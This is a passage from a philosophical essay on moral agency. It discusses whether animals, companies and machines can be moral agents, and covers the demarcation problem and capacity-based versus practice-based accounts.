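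Delon (2024) reconstructs the argument in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*. An emotion can be about something, and it can be mistaken. The dog's distress is about the other dog's injury, and if the distress is not mistaken, the injury is bad. The dog needs only some reliable sensitivity to suffering that moves it to help, not the ability to think "this is bad". Rowlands thinks that moral agency requires more, namely understanding what one is doing, its likely consequences, and how to evaluate them.

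Rowlands points out in the interview *Animal Morality* that people also act morally without reflecting, as when someone jumps into a pond to save a drowning child. But he thinks it would be silly to hold animals responsible, as medieval courts did by putting them on trial.

Delon doubts that Rowlands can claim both that animals like Grace act for moral reasons and that they aren't responsible for what they do. On one popular theory, people are responsible for an act if it shows good will, ill will or indifference, and they show good will by responding to what makes an act right, even if they don't think of it as right. This is why Arpaly praises Huckleberry Finn. If Grace responds to another elephant's suffering in this way, then on this theory she seems to be responsible too. If her lack of understanding means that she isn't responsible, Delon thinks it is less clear what it means to say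 that she acts for a *moral* reason.

In earlier work, Rowlands tried to separate moral motives from responsibility with the example of two ten-year-old boys who murdered a toddler in England in 1993. He thinks their motives were evil even though they were too young to be responsible. Delon answers that a court convicted them, and that we may judge children's motives partly to teach them, a reason that doesn't apply to elephants.

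Rowlands can defend his distinction in another way. A woman who jumps into a pond without thinking is responsible partly because she *could* have thought about it. If she had noticed that the child was only diving for coins, or that jumping in would drown someone else, she could have taken this as a reason not to jump. As far as we know, the Chilean dog couldn't have asked itself whether it ought to cross the road, and we wouldn't have called it a coward if it had been too frightened to cross. So acting for a moral reason may require less than being able to do wrong, and the usual definition of a moral agent combines the two because they go together in adult humans.

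Other philosophers accept that some animals are responsible. According to Delon, Asia Ferrin thinks they may be responsible to each other but not to us, since we can't communicate with them well enough to hold them to account. Behdadi, in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, argues that a moral agent is one who takes part in a practice of holding others responsible, and that dogs and their relatives do this when they play. For example, a dog that bites too hard may bow to show that it is still playing, and its partner may accept this or refuse to go on. The bow resembles an apology, but it could just be a way to keep the game going.

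Calling animals moral agents might not be good for them either. Delon cites research in which people gave an animal lower moral standing if they saw it as harmful, however intelligent or sentient it was. Farmers who already dislike wolves might treat them even worse if they thought wolves were to blame for killing sheep.

### Can a company have a conscience?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. As Laukyte (2017) explains in *Artificial agents among us*, List and Pettit count something as an agent if it represents how things are, has aims, and acts on both. A group can do this without having a conscious mind of its own. To be responsible, a group must also face a choice that matters morally and be able to judge what is at stake.

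List and Pettit argue that a company's judgments can differ from those of its directors, which is their best-known reply to the objection that the judgments are really the directors' own. Suppose three directors agree that their company owes a customer compensation if and only if its heater caused her fire and the company knew of the fault. Anna accepts both claims, Bill accepts only the first, and Cara accepts only the second. Each claim has a majority of two to one, so if the company's rule is to vote on each claim and accept what follows, it will pay, even though only Anna thinks it owes anything.

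So a company can reach a moral conclusion that most of its members reject. But the directors made every judgment that led to it, and people chose the rule for combining those judgments. If all three directors were like the efficient planner, the company could recognize a moral reason only if an earlier board had left it a list of rules to follow.

A company can admit that it sold a dangerous heater, compensate the customer and change how it tests its products, all without feeling guilty. If that is enough to accept blame, companies may pass a test that many philosophers designed for people who have feelings. The law is weaker evidence that companies are moral agents. Asaro notes that courts can make companies pay for the harm their products do, but he says that legal and moral responsibility are different.

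Laukyte argues that if artificial agents share the features for which we give companies rights, it would be inconsistent to refuse them similar rights because they aren't human. She acknowledges that List and Pettit seem to reject the comparison, but says they had only very simple robots in mind.

### The demarcation problem

Behdadi and Munthe think any attempt to draw a line between people and machines faces a *demarcation problem*. A criterion strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some humans whom we ought to include, while one loose enough to include all those humans may admit machines that we have no good ethical reason to include.

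Wallach and Vallor's demanding standard of moral understanding would probably exclude most adults as well as today's machines. A standard that requires only correct answers in clear cases will include a teenager with a mild intellectual disability, but it may also include a program that looks the answers up. Philosophers face a similar problem about moral patients, because a test of intelligence that excludes pigs will also exclude some humans.

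Supporters of a sentience requirement still need an argument that a being without feelings can't do wrong. The requirement seems to avoid the problem, since it would include the teenager and exclude any machine that feels nothing. But classifying these cases the way we prefer doesn't make it right. A rule that moral agents must have been born would classify them the same way, and nobody thinks birth is what makes a person blameworthy.

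Exclusion is also a less serious problem for moral agency than for moral patiency. If we decide that someone isn't a moral patient, we may feel free to hurt them, whereas a baby loses nothing when we decide not to blame her. But exclusion can be insulting. A man with early dementia who has broken a promise may want his wife to accept his apology rather than tell him it was only his illness. Behdadi and Munthe aren't sure how serious the problem is, and think there may be good ethical reasons to exclude some people whom we now hold responsible.

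### Asking whom to include

Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far machines should take part in practices where we normally assume the participants are moral agents, instead of asking what the conditions for moral agency are and whether machines meet them. They think philosophers use so many different concepts of moral agency that they often don't really disagree, and that the debate gives little help to people who have to make decisions about machines.

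We could then ask whether the hospital robot should decide who gets the last dose, whether it should have to give patients its reasons, and whether a patient's family should direct their anger at the robot or at the hospital. We might answer yes to the first two and still say that the family should blame the hospital. Behdadi and Munthe mention Sven Nyholm's idea that people and machines could share responsibility when they work together, and John Sullins's comparison of machines with dogs bred and trained for particular jobs. For very advanced machines, they think a better comparison is children, whom we hold more responsible as they grow up. When to hold a machine more responsible would depend on how valuable its work is, what harm it might do, and how its involvement would affect society.

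Véliz finds this unsatisfying. She says we ask whether machines are moral agents because the answer has practical consequences. If they aren't, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do. If they are, presumably we should sue them when they break the law, send them to jail and recognize their rights.

She seems right about blame and punishment. Before we decide whether the family should blame the robot, we need to know whether it could have recognized a moral reason to act differently. But we don't need to know this to decide whether it should explain its decisions or who should pay when it makes a mistake. Behdadi and Munthe also say that the features philosophers have proposed as conditions for moral agency can still be considerations in the new debate. So a debate about whom to blame would have to cover much the same features, without calling them conditions for moral agency.

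Philosophers are still looking for such conditions. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) treats moral reasoning as one of three necessary capacities, though it doesn't require machines to reason as humans do. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a system's capacities matter less than whether it has a position in a normative practice. On this view, people give each other that position by keeping track of what each has committed to. We can assess a language model's output, but the model doesn't keep track of commitments itself, so it has no such position.

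### Capacities and practices

If moral agency is only a status that people give each other, it is hard to explain how they could be wrong to withhold it. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) notes that slaveholding societies refused to recognize enslaved people as moral agents, although enslaved people plainly had the capacities for moral agency. Stenseke thinks an account based on capacities can explain this mistake better but can miss how much morality depends on relationships. For example, we expect things of a close friend that it would be odd to expect of a stranger.

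Stenseke tries to join the two approaches by arguing that capacities and practices create each other. This happens over the history of a species and a culture, as a person grows up, and in everyday dealings. A father may ask his three-year-old how her brother felt when she took his toy, long before she can give much of an answer. Being asked helps her learn to think about how others feel, and as she improves, her father expects more of her. In *Towards a Transrelational Theory of Moral Agency*, Stenseke says that moral relationships include the facts about what someone is like but go beyond them.

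This is a plausible account of how people become moral agents, but it doesn't settle who is one when people's treatment of a being doesn't match its capacities. We learn to speak because people talk to us, but talking to a cat doesn't teach it to speak. Similarly, someone may treat a robot as a friend and expect it to keep its promises, even though it may be unable to see why promises matter. Stenseke thinks that people's dealings with machines aren't yet stable and regular enough to create substantial norms, and that machines might eventually have relationships with us that we shouldn't measure against human ones.

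His account does give a reason to include some beings before they qualify. If a child learns to take responsibility partly because adults treat her as a little more responsible than she is, waiting until she can take responsibility could prevent her from ever learning to. The same would be true of a machine only if taking part in our practices taught it to recognize moral reasons, and not just which apologies people accept.
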